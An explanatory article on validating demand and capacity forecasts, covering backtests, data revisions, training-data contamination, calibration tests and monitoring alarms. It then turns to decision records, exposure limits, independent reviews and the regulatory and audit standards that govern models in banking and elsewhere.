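Suppose a clothing chain wants to test a model that forecasts demand for winter gloves, which it must order in spring. A sound backtest has six steps.

1. List many past order dates instead of one, because a single date could fall just before an unusually mild winter. Forecasters call these rolling origins.
2. For each date, rebuild the data as they stood on that day. This version of the data is called the data vintage.
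3. Train the model only on outcomes that the chain knew by that day, and forecast the months that the order has to cover, here six to nine months ahead.
4. Make the same forecasts with a naive method, such as repeating last winter's sales.
5. Feed both sets of forecasts into the chain's ordering rule and add up the cost of unsold gloves and missed sales.
6. Choose the model and its settings on the earlier dates, and judge them only on the later ones.

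Testers often shorten the forecast horizon by accident when they give a model new real data partway through a test. In an experiment in *t0*, a model's error was about 30% higher when it forecast 3,072 steps from a single date than when it received the real data again every 1,024 steps. A buyer who must commit once will face the higher error.

Lower error may also add little profit. *t0* includes a test by the company Macrocosm on hourly Texas electricity prices from January 2024 to May 2026, forecast at 9 a.m. the day before. The two t0 models had 38% lower error than a naive forecast that repeated the latest complete day. Simulated trading on their forecasts earned about $15.0 million, compared with $14.1 million for the naive forecast. Another foundation model, TiRex-2, had 35% lower error, but trading on its forecasts earned $11.2 million, less than a rule that sold every hour without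 a forecast. Macrocosm also picked the best of five trading rules for each model after seeing the results, which breaks step 6, so the profits are probably too high.

The choice of test data can also determine which model ranks first. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a tester could have made 46% of the models look like the best by picking four datasets to suit each one.

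### Data that changed after the decision

Statistical agencies revise their figures. An estimate of January's employment may change in March and again after an annual review, and a file downloaded today usually holds only the latest version. If a firm tests its model on today's file, the model uses numbers that nobody had when the firm placed its orders. A company's own records also change, for instance when customers return goods. A firm can avoid this problem by keeping a dated copy of every input. For American economic data, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old versions in an archive called ALFRED.

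Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, describes how to rebuild a vintage, meaning the data as it stood on a past date. Each archived figure has a start and end date, and the tester uses only figures that were current on the decision date. Outcomes are also revised, so if the firm scores forecasts against the figure as it stands 180 days after publication, it can't train on that figure until the 180 days have passed.

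Ahmed also used artificial data to measure the effect of including revised inputs by mistake. Error was 10% lower when the target was the later, revised figure and 20% higher when it was the first published one. Only the increase was clearly larger than chance would produce. Because a leak can make a model look better or worse, a firm can't correct for it by marking the score down.

### Test data the model has already seen

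Dated copies of the data can't ensure a fair test of a pretrained model, because the model may have trained on the test period. The public GIFT-Eval pretraining corpus, which many foundation models use, includes electricity demand for Victoria, Australia, twice under different names. According to Meyer and colleagues, one version is a subset of the other with its values divided by 1,000. A software guide tests models on the last two months of 2014 in this series. *t0* repeats the test on the same weeks of 2024, which the corpus can't contain because all its real series end before 2022.

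| Model | Error in 2014 (MW) | Share of naive error | Error in 2024 (MW) | Share of naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha | 144 | 44% | 380 | 62% |
| Chronos-2 (small) | 160 | 48% | 369 | 60% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 188 | 57% | 477 | 78% |
| Same hour the day before | 331 | 100% | 615 | 100% |

The naive forecast's error nearly doubled, so a harder period accounted for much of the increase in the models' error. But the models' accuracy also worsened relative to the naive forecast. This could be because they were trained on 2014 data, or because demand changed in ways that made the newer period harder for them in particular.

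Test data that a forecasting model has not already trained on are scarce. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Excluding the test series from training may not make the test fair, because related series can contain information about the test period. In an experiment they describe, a model forecast ridership on the Madrid metro without having trained on it. Its error was 43% lower when its training data included bus, road and train ridership from the test months than when those series stopped before the test began.

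Other evidence suggests that pretraining contamination has a smaller effect. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) matched rain-gauge records day by day against the training files of Chronos. Its score was at most 5% to 6% better on the gauges it had trained on than on nearby gauges missing from the files. When the researchers planted copies of a series in the training data, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast it noticeably better. Chronos had probably seen each day of the rain data about once. Yang and colleagues warn that results may differ for other models and data.

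In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied stock-return models trained on data up to successive years. For the American market, models trained past the forecast date had higher errors than the model that stopped before it in 18 of 20 comparisons. When the training data covered companies worldwide, the typical effect of training past the forecast date was a small improvement.

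Chen and colleagues recommend recording the last date of the inputs separately from the last date of the training data. Meyer and colleagues would test only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. For a model trained up to August 2026, that leaves a few months of test data, less than a full yearly cycle. Testing on a firm's private sales records partly solves this problem, since they are unlikely to be in any public corpus. But a model trained on other companies' sales from 2020 has still learned how the pandemic affected sales.

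### How many misses show that a range is too narrow

With a clean set of forecasts and outcomes, the firm can test whether its 90% ranges deserve the name. If they do, and the forecasts are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in n forecasts is

(number of ways to choose k of the n forecasts) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k)

If a system's 90% ranges are well calibrated, an average of five outcomes in 50 forecasts will fall outside them. The chance of ten or more such misses is about 2.5%, so ten misses are good evidence that the ranges are too narrow. The table gives the smallest number of misses that well-calibrated ranges would reach less than 5% of the time, and the chance that each of two poorly calibrated systems would reach that number.

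| Forecasts | Misses needed | Honest ranges | Ranges that really cover 80% | Ranges that really cover 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% | 32% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% | 62% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% | 95% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 87% | Over 99% |

A firm that checks a system's 90% ranges against five capital decisions needs three misses before it treats the ranges as too narrow, because accurate ranges would produce two or more misses 8% of the time. If the ranges cover only 60% of outcomes, the firm would see three or more misses only 32% of the time. About a third of the time, it would see one miss or none, and the system's record would look normal.

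The table also overstates how much a test can show when outcomes move together, and Ahmed warns against using this calculation for such forecasts. Suppose the 50 forecasts cover five products in each of ten weeks, and a heat wave puts all five out of range at once. Two bad weeks like this would produce ten misses, and even correctly sized ranges have two or more bad weeks 26% of the time.

A firm therefore can't validate its rare, large decisions by their own record.

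### What can stand in for a track record

The firm can pool similar projects from several divisions or companies. Ten firms with five plants each would provide 50 outcomes. The pool has to include projects that owners cancelled or sold at a loss. It provides less evidence than its size suggests if one event affected many of the projects, as the 2008 recession affected all 12 utilities in the study of load forecasts.

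Reference-class forecasting uses such a pool to make the forecast as well as to check it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, put it into practice for the UK Department for Transport. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Work out the distribution of their cost overruns.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution, and add an uplift to its estimate according to the risk of overrun the owner will accept.

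In one class of transport projects, 40% overran by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%. An owner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overrunning would add 32% to the estimate. For a rail project estimated at £4 billion, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an uplift of £1.6 billion for an even chance of overrun and £2.7 billion for a 10% chance. The owner's median forecast is then £5.6 billion and the 90% quantile is £6.7 billion. Adding these uplifts moves the best guess toward the class average, like the correction for the optimizer's curse, and widens the range to match the class. According to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Britain's Treasury and transport ministry based the uplifts in their appraisal rules on such forecasts.

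*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says the hardest part of reference class forecasting is finding valid data for the class, and acknowledges that the method may miss outcomes without precedent. A utility that forecasts data-center load has few finished projects to compare against. Optimism can also return when a project's owner argues that it is safer than others in its class. Much of the case for the method comes from Flyvbjerg, who helped develop it, so it is weak evidence that the method beats the alternatives.

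A firm can also test the parts of a forecast that repeat often. The case for a power plant to serve data centers depends on how many proposed sites connect, how late they are and how steadily they use electricity. Dominion's large data centers already use electricity less steadily than planners assumed new customers would, so a utility could question that assumption years before the plant opened. The whole plan can still be wrong when each part is fairly accurate, because several small errors can add up in the same direction.

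### Stress tests built on scenarios

A backtest covers only conditions that have occurred. In an October 2026 paper calling for stress scenarios in benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual robustness tests, which add random noise or blank out values, don't resemble real failures. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages happened at the same time, and load models that had done well on ordinary data failed.

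One proposal is for testers to build each scenario with an explicit rule that alters real data, and to publish the rule's settings and a difficulty level with the results. The settings should be quantities that an expert recognizes, such as the size of a surge or the length of an outage. The scenarios should cover four kinds of failure: a temporary event in one series, a temporary event that breaks the links between series, a lasting change in one series, and a failure that spreads through several series.

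For example, the warehouse from the section on changing conditions ships 100 pallets a week, and its planner books trucks up to the top of the forecast's 80% range. The tester raises shipments by different amounts and counts the pallets left without truck space until the forecasts catch up.

| Scenario | Pallets without truck space |
|---|---|
| Shipments rise by 25 a week | 24 |
| Shipments rise by 50 a week | 58 |
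| Shipments rise by 100 a week | 123 |
| Shipments rise by 50, and the records for the first two weeks are lost | 145 |

Losing two weeks of records does more harm than doubling the size of the jump. Testing the jump and the missing data separately would not show this.

Zhao and colleagues answer three objections to testing forecasting models on altered data. The first is that larger models will have seen enough crises, and they reply that the next crisis may differ from all of them. The second is that historical events are more realistic, and they reply that there are too few of them to test with. The third is that developers will tune their models to the published settings, and they reply that testers can hold back some combinations. Altered data also reduce contamination, since a model that trained on the original series did not train on the altered one.

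Their paper makes an argument and tests no models. It leaves open where the outcomes used in scoring come from. If a scenario changes demand as well as the inputs, the tester has to invent the resulting demand, and the score depends on that invention. A firm can still use the results to find how large a shock its plan can absorb, but not how likely that shock is.

### Running a new model beside the old one

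Before relying on a new model, a firm can run it in shadow, recording its forecasts while still acting on the old model's. The firm time-stamps each forecast and keeps the new model frozen during the trial, as Ahmed recommends. The model can't have trained on outcomes that hadn't happened when it made its forecasts, so shadow running avoids both of the leaks described above.

Comparing a new forecasting model with an existing one can take a long time. Suppose the new model would save $1,000 a week on average, but the weekly difference between the models typically varies by $4,000. After n weeks, the average saving is uncertain by $4,000 ÷ √n, so the firm needs 64 weeks before the average saving is twice its uncertainty.

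A shadow run can't show how staff or suppliers would react to the new forecasts. The outcomes also depend on orders based on the old model's forecasts. If the old model led a shop to order 100 units and they all sold, the shop can't tell whether the new model's forecast of 130 was closer to demand.

### Measuring what each step adds

A forecast often passes through a model, a planner and a sales meeting before anyone orders stock. Forecast value added measures how much each step improves on the one before it, starting from a naive forecast. *Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2023) describes the measure's purpose as removing overrides that don't increase accuracy. The studies of planners' adjustments described earlier showed that there are often many such overrides.

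Doherty, who writes for the software company Lokad, criticizes the measure for assuming that accuracy is worth pursuing. The objection holds whenever a shortage and a surplus cost different amounts. Suppose a firm orders the forecast figure each week, and demand over four weeks is 90, 100, 110 and 140 units. Each missing unit costs $40 and each leftover unit costs $10.

| Step | Weekly order | Average error | Total cost |
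|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's demand | 120, 90, 100, 110 | 20 | $2,300 |
| Model | 110 | 15 | $1,500 |
| Planner lowers it | 100 | 15 | $2,100 |
| Sales meeting raises it | 130 | 25 | $1,300 |

Measured by forecast error alone, the planner does no harm and the firm should cancel the sales meeting, but in money the planner wastes $600 and the meeting saves $800. The meeting helps only because the firm orders the amount given by a single-number forecast, and ordering the 80% quantile would provide the same benefit more reliably. Four weeks are far too few to judge anyone, but the firm should score every step in money as well as in error. The Zillow court filings lack a calculation of this kind, which would compare the model's price, the offer and the resale price.

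### Alarms after launch

Repeating the coverage test every few months while a model is in use makes a false alarm more likely. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that such tests are valid only for a period fixed in advance. If each quarterly test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five years is about 40%.

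Their alternative uses e-values, which work like a running bet against the forecasts. In a simple version for 90% ranges, the firm bets that outcomes miss the range 30% of the time. It starts with 1, then multiplies by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 after each miss and by 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78 after each hit. If each range does have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the bet gains nothing on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches the alarm level of 20 is at most 1 in 20. Three misses at the start take the total to 27 and set off the alarm.

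After a long good record, this alarm is slow to detect a sudden failure. After 60 forecasts with six misses, the bet has shrunk below 0.001, and if the system suddenly failed, the bet would take dozens of forecasts to reach 20. The firm can instead reset the bet to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then eventually happen, on average at least 20 forecasts apart if the alarm is set at 20, and at least 200 apart if it is set at 200.

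The right setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the firm forecasts weekly, a false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate, and each week of undetected failure costs $3,000. If the miss rate jumps to 40%, an alarm set at 20 sounds after about 10 weeks and one set at 200 after about 18. The higher setting costs $24,000 more per real failure but saves up to $11,700 a year in false alarms, so it can be cheaper overall only if the model fails less often than about once every two years.

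Long horizons make monitoring harder because the forecasts overlap. For forecasts k steps ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) multiplies the alarm level by 2.718 × ln(k), which raises it from 20 to 97 for monthly forecasts six months ahead. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes another correction, which changes the e-values instead of the alarm level but makes the test much less likely to detect a real problem.

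A firm may want separate alarms for different faults in a forecasting model, because a single alarm doesn't show which fault set it off. For loan models, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a monitor that takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks whether they fell on the loans that the model rated riskier. If a recession raises every borrower's risk in the same proportion, this alarm should not go off, because the model still ranks borrowers correctly. The lender needs another alarm for the total number of defaults, which affects how much money it loses.

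## Auditing the decision through records, limits, rules and outside auditors

A firm can build the wrong plant from a good forecast, or the right plant from a bad one if a second error happens to cancel the first. Statistical tests measure only the forecast's quality, so an auditor judging the decision has to separate the effects of the forecast, the changes people made to it, the rule that turned it into a quantity, and luck.

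### One cold store, two outcomes

Suppose a food distributor is choosing how many pallet places to build in a new cold store. Each place costs $10 a month to own, used or not. When the store is full, the firm rents places elsewhere, and each rented place costs $40 a month more than one of its own. The critical ratio is 40 ÷ (40 + 10), or 80%.

In March a model forecasts the level at which monthly demand will settle. The forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 pallets and a standard deviation of 200, so the rule gives 1,168 places. The sales manager expects a supermarket chain to sign a contract and raises every figure in the forecast by 20%, which changes the result to 1,402. The board approves 1,500 because the builder has a standard design of that size.

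| Places | Expected monthly cost, by the model's forecast | Cost if demand settles at 1,300 | Cost if demand settles at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,168 (model and rule) | $2,800 | $5,280 | $2,680 |
| 1,402 (after the manager's 20%) | $4,100 | $1,020 | $5,020 |
| 1,500 (after the board rounds up) | $5,020 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The manager's change saves $4,260 a month if demand settles at 1,300 and wastes $2,340 a month if it settles at 900. Neither result is enough to judge the manager or the model, which forecast a 7% chance of demand above 1,300. A reviewer learns more from the manager's reason for the change. If the supermarket signed and its pallets account for the extra demand, the manager had information missing from the model's data. If demand rose because a rival's cold store burned down, the manager's reason was wrong and the saving came from luck.

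A reviewer can judge the board's change without waiting for the outcome. Even if the manager's figures were right, 1,500 places would cost on average about $250 a month more than 1,402, or $30,000 over ten years. The board made a good decision if the standard design saved more than that.

The distributor could also have reached the right size from a bad forecast. If the model's figures were all a sixth too low and the manager added 20% only out of optimism, the rule would have given the right capacity. But the firm would have no reason to expect the manager's optimism to offset the model's error on its next project.

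### What to write down at the time

A reviewer can work this out only from notes made before anyone knew the outcome. The distributor's record might look like this.

| Entry | What the distributor records in March |
|---|---|
| Forecast as issued | March 3: 10% quantile 744, median 1,000, 80% quantile 1,168, 90% quantile 1,256 |
| Data and model version | Shipments up to February 28; version 4.1 of the model |
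| Override | Plus 20%, by the sales manager; a supermarket chain should sign by June |
| Rule applied | Build to the 80% quantile, based on costs of $10 and $40 |
| Departure from the rule | 1,402 rounded up to 1,500, by the board, to use a standard design |
| Alternatives rejected | Build 1,000 places with room to extend; rent for another year |
| Condition for stopping | Leave out the last 400 places if the chain hasn't signed by September 1 |

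The firm has to save the forecast, because a later run would use revised data and perhaps a newer version of the model. Recording the rejected alternatives lets a reviewer check whether the firm passed up a cheaper way to keep its options open, such as building in stages. The firm should set the condition for stopping the project in March, before it has spent money or anyone's reputation depends on the project.

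An organization needs this record even if it keeps an inventory of its models. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, lists what institutions should record about each significant model, including its owner, version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and latest review. The distributor could fill in every field and still be unable to explain why it built 1,500 places.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, comes closer in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It expects banks to justify each overlay, set criteria for reducing or removing it, and show decision makers the results with and without it. Under these principles, the distributor's board would have seen both 1,168 and 1,402. Zillow's overlays would have been less dangerous with a written condition for ending them. If the same overlay keeps recurring, a bank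 should consider whether the model needs rebuilding.

### Limits that depend on the money at stake

A firm can limit the damage from a bad model by capping the money that depends on it:

cap = loss the firm can bear ÷ share of the money it would lose if the model were badly wrong

Suppose a dealer buys used trucks at prices set by a model. If it can bear a loss of $12 million and thinks a bad error could cost it 6% of what it pays, its cap on purchases is $200 million. The cap also limits how fast it can buy. If trucks take four months to sell, and the dealer needs two more months of sales to be confident that its prices are too high, it will have bought at bad prices for six months. At $40 million a month it would have spent $240 million, so it should buy no more than about $33 million a month.

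The cap should include purchases the firm has agreed to but not yet paid for, like the homes that Zillow still had to buy while closing its home-buying business. Models that share data or assumptions should also share a cap, because they can fail together. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), American bank supervisors recommend assessing this combined risk.

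Larger commitments can also need approval from more senior people. Under E-23, a model's risk rating determines who may approve it and can limit how the institution uses it. The rating should reflect how much harm an error could do, which may have little to do with how advanced the model is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, gives an example in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. A simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

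Having a person approve every automated decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A planner who approves 400 orders a day at one minute each spends almost seven hours on approvals, with no time to question any order. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than approving each decision.

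A pause works best if the firm decides in advance what triggers it. The PRA expects banks to set a limit on a model's errors and, once errors pass it, to switch to other models, monitor more closely or recalibrate. A bank may also bar a faulty model from particular uses. OSFI says institutions should have contingency plans for models that fail. The truck dealer could plan to halve its purchases and cut its offers by 5% until someone without a buying target lifts the pause.

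### Reviews by people who did not sponsor the project

A review after the investment compares the record with what happened. The project's sponsors shouldn't lead the review, since they have a stake in its findings. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes the ideal model reviewer as an independent expert with enough standing in the organization to get things changed. The same qualities suit a project reviewer.

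The firm should pick projects for review in advance or at random. If it reviews only the failures, it will miss successes that were due to luck, such as a cold store that filled because a rival had a fire. Reviewers should also expect results to fall somewhat short of forecasts because of the optimizer's curse, even if everyone did their job well.

Direct evidence that these reviews improve later decisions is thin and old. Myers, Gordon and Hamer found in 1991 that companies with more sophisticated reviews of their capital spending tended to perform better. Gordon and Smith reported in 1992 that the benefit depended on features of the company, including how much more its division managers knew about their projects than head office did. Neither study can rule out that well-run companies both perform better and review more. In the experiment described earlier, people kept making harmful adjustments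 while a screen showed them their losses, which is a reason to doubt that feedback alone changes behavior.

Reviews are more likely to help when they find a repeated fault that the firm can fix with a rule, because the firm can see at once when someone breaks the rule. Suppose a board has changed the recommended capacity on eight projects and raised it every time. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all eight changes would go in the same direction only once in 128 cases. The firm can then require the board to identify a saving in writing for every increase, years before it knows how the eight projects turned out.

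### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have the most detailed guidance on models, and it differs between countries.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | SR 26-2 | SS1/23 | E-23 |
| In effect | Since April 2026 | Since May 2024 | From May 2027 |
| Mainly for | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate required capital | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
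| Technology | Excludes generative and agentic AI | Any | Any, including machine learning |

The American guidance, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011, is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new guidance defines a model more narrowly. The definition leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, so a capacity plan that adds 5% to last year's demand is not a model. Under SS1/23, a British bank should consider applying some of the same controls to a complex rule or algorithm that isn't a model but matters to its decisions.

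The American guidance treats a gradient-boosting forecast of credit losses as a model but does not cover a language model that adjusts the forecast. The OCC's November framework covers such systems, which the OCC calls "super intelligence" following an executive order of October 2026. It gives examiners points to consider and lets banks decide how to meet them. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have received their own examination questions and risk tiers, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The federal agencies also plan to ask for public comment on AI models, according to KPMG (2026).

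SS1/23 reaches further into ordinary planning. It applies to any model that informs a business decision, which the PRA says includes strategic decisions, so a British bank's forecast of how many branches it needs falls under the statement. Each bank must make a senior manager accountable for its control of models. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) made only a minor change to the statement in April. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the statement has "enforcement bite" and notes that the PRA has added no new rules specific to AI.

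Canada's 2017 guideline applied only to deposit-taking institutions, while the new one also covers insurers. Institutions asked OSFI to narrow the definition of a model, but OSFI intentionally kept it broad. The definition includes methods based on judgment as well as statistics. Excessive overrides can be a reason to retire a model.

### When a forecast enters the accounts

Financial auditors have no duty to ask whether a company should have built a plant or bought a house. They examine a forecast only if it affects a figure in the financial statements. If the supermarket chain leaves and half the cold store stands empty, the distributor may have to estimate how much value the building has lost, and that estimate depends on a demand forecast. Zillow's write-down of its homes was this kind of estimate.

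In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2501*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They can test an estimate in one or more of these ways:

1. Test the company's own process, including its data, methods and main assumptions.
2. Make an independent estimate and compare the two.
3. Look at later events, such as the sale of a similar cold store two months after the accounts closed, if they reflect conditions on the date of the accounts.

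Auditors also check whether assumptions agree across estimates. If the distributor assumes rising demand when it values the building and falling demand when it values its stock, it must explain the difference. For the most uncertain estimates, auditors must understand how managers tested the effect of changing their assumptions.

The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, also requires American auditors to review the previous year's significant estimates for signs of management bias. Many other countries use *ISA 540 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), under which auditors review how earlier estimates turned out to see where the current ones could be wrong. According to the IAASB's earlier *ISA 540*, an estimate that proved wrong isn't necessarily a misstatement, because later events also affect the outcome. Auditors therefore have to distinguish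 a poor estimate from bad luck, as the cold store's reviewer did.

The look-back is a weak test of a single estimate but a better test of a long series. Even if a company's estimates were unbiased, three in a row would err in the same direction 25% of the time, and five in a row would do so about 6% of the time.

The IAASB opened a review of the revised standard in February 2026. An international group of audit regulators replied that the standard was clearer but that auditors still struggle to apply it, according to *IFIAR issues a statement* (2026), from the Swiss audit regulator. IFAC (2026), the accountancy profession's international federation, asked for help auditing "black box" models, which make it harder for auditors to use their own judgment.

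### Companies outside finance

The EU AI Act covers companies in every industry, but its main duties depend on how a system affects people. According to IBM's summary, companies need risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release for high-risk systems. High-risk uses include scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, pricing life and health insurance, and serving as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or water. A lender that used a model like Upstart's on European consumers would have to meet these duties.

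Forecasts of fan sales, house prices or the size of a plant are not on the high-risk list, however much money depends on them. Among staffing systems, one that assigns tasks according to workers' individual behavior is high-risk, but one that only predicts how many workers a warehouse needs next week is not.

A retailer, manufacturer or home-buying company therefore has no general legal duty in any of these places to test the model behind an order or a factory, to record why managers overrode it, or to review the result. Its directors owe a duty of care, but American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith on reasonable information. Listed companies must keep controls over their financial reporting, but those controls need not cover the forecasts behind their spending. Utilities are a partial exception, because many must file their plans with regulators.

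### What investor suits add

Shareholders can sue listed companies that these rules miss, as they did Zillow and Opendoor. The suits are about what a company disclosed about its model, so even a verdict for the shareholders wouldn't show that the model was bad. A company may have to settle over a good model if it praised the model too much, and it has little to fear from these suits over a poor model it never mentions.

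The threat of a lawsuit can still improve how companies check their models. An executive who wants to tell investors that the company's pricing has improved needs evidence, and a decision record would provide it. If a case goes far enough, shareholders can also demand internal documents.

The threat may also make companies say less about their models in public, which leaves investors less informed. Staff may write vaguer reasons for their overrides if they expect a lawyer to read them.

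### Cost, delay and paperwork

Reviews can cost more than they save. Suppose an independent review delays the cold store by two months. Until the store opens, the distributor rents about 1,000 places elsewhere, which costs $40,000 a month more than owning them. Even a well-sized store would cost $2,800 a month in idle and missing places, so the delay costs a net $37,200 a month, or about $74,000 in total. If the model's forecast is right, cutting the store from 1,500 places to 1,168 saves $2,220 a month, or about $266,000 over ten years. The review is worth the delay only if it has more than a 28% chance of getting the board to make that cut. Running the review while the architect is still drawing up the plans avoids most of the cost of delay.

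For small decisions, a full review is rarely worth the effort. EFAA, which represents accountants for small and medium-sized businesses in Europe, says the revised ISA 540 has improved audits but its documentation requirements are a burden for small firms, especially for simple estimates. A distributor that places thousands of stock orders a year can have software record each forecast and override, then review a random 1% by hand.

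Audits can also check the paperwork without testing the judgment behind it. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists common failures at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors only asked managers about their main assumptions or redid the arithmetic. Others never identified which assumptions mattered. The distributor's 20% increase would pass both the questioning and the arithmetic check, since the manager can explain it and 1,168 × 1.2 is 1,402. To test it, an auditor would have to ask the supermarket chain or look up how many of the contracts the manager predicted in earlier years were signed.

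A firm can test a record by asking someone who had no part in the decision to reproduce the final number from it. The PRA expects banks to document their models well enough for an outside expert to reproduce the results. A reviewer using the distributor's record should be able to get from 1,000 to 1,168, then to 1,402 and 1,500. If the reviewer can't get from 1,402 to 1,500, whoever took the last step didn't write it down.
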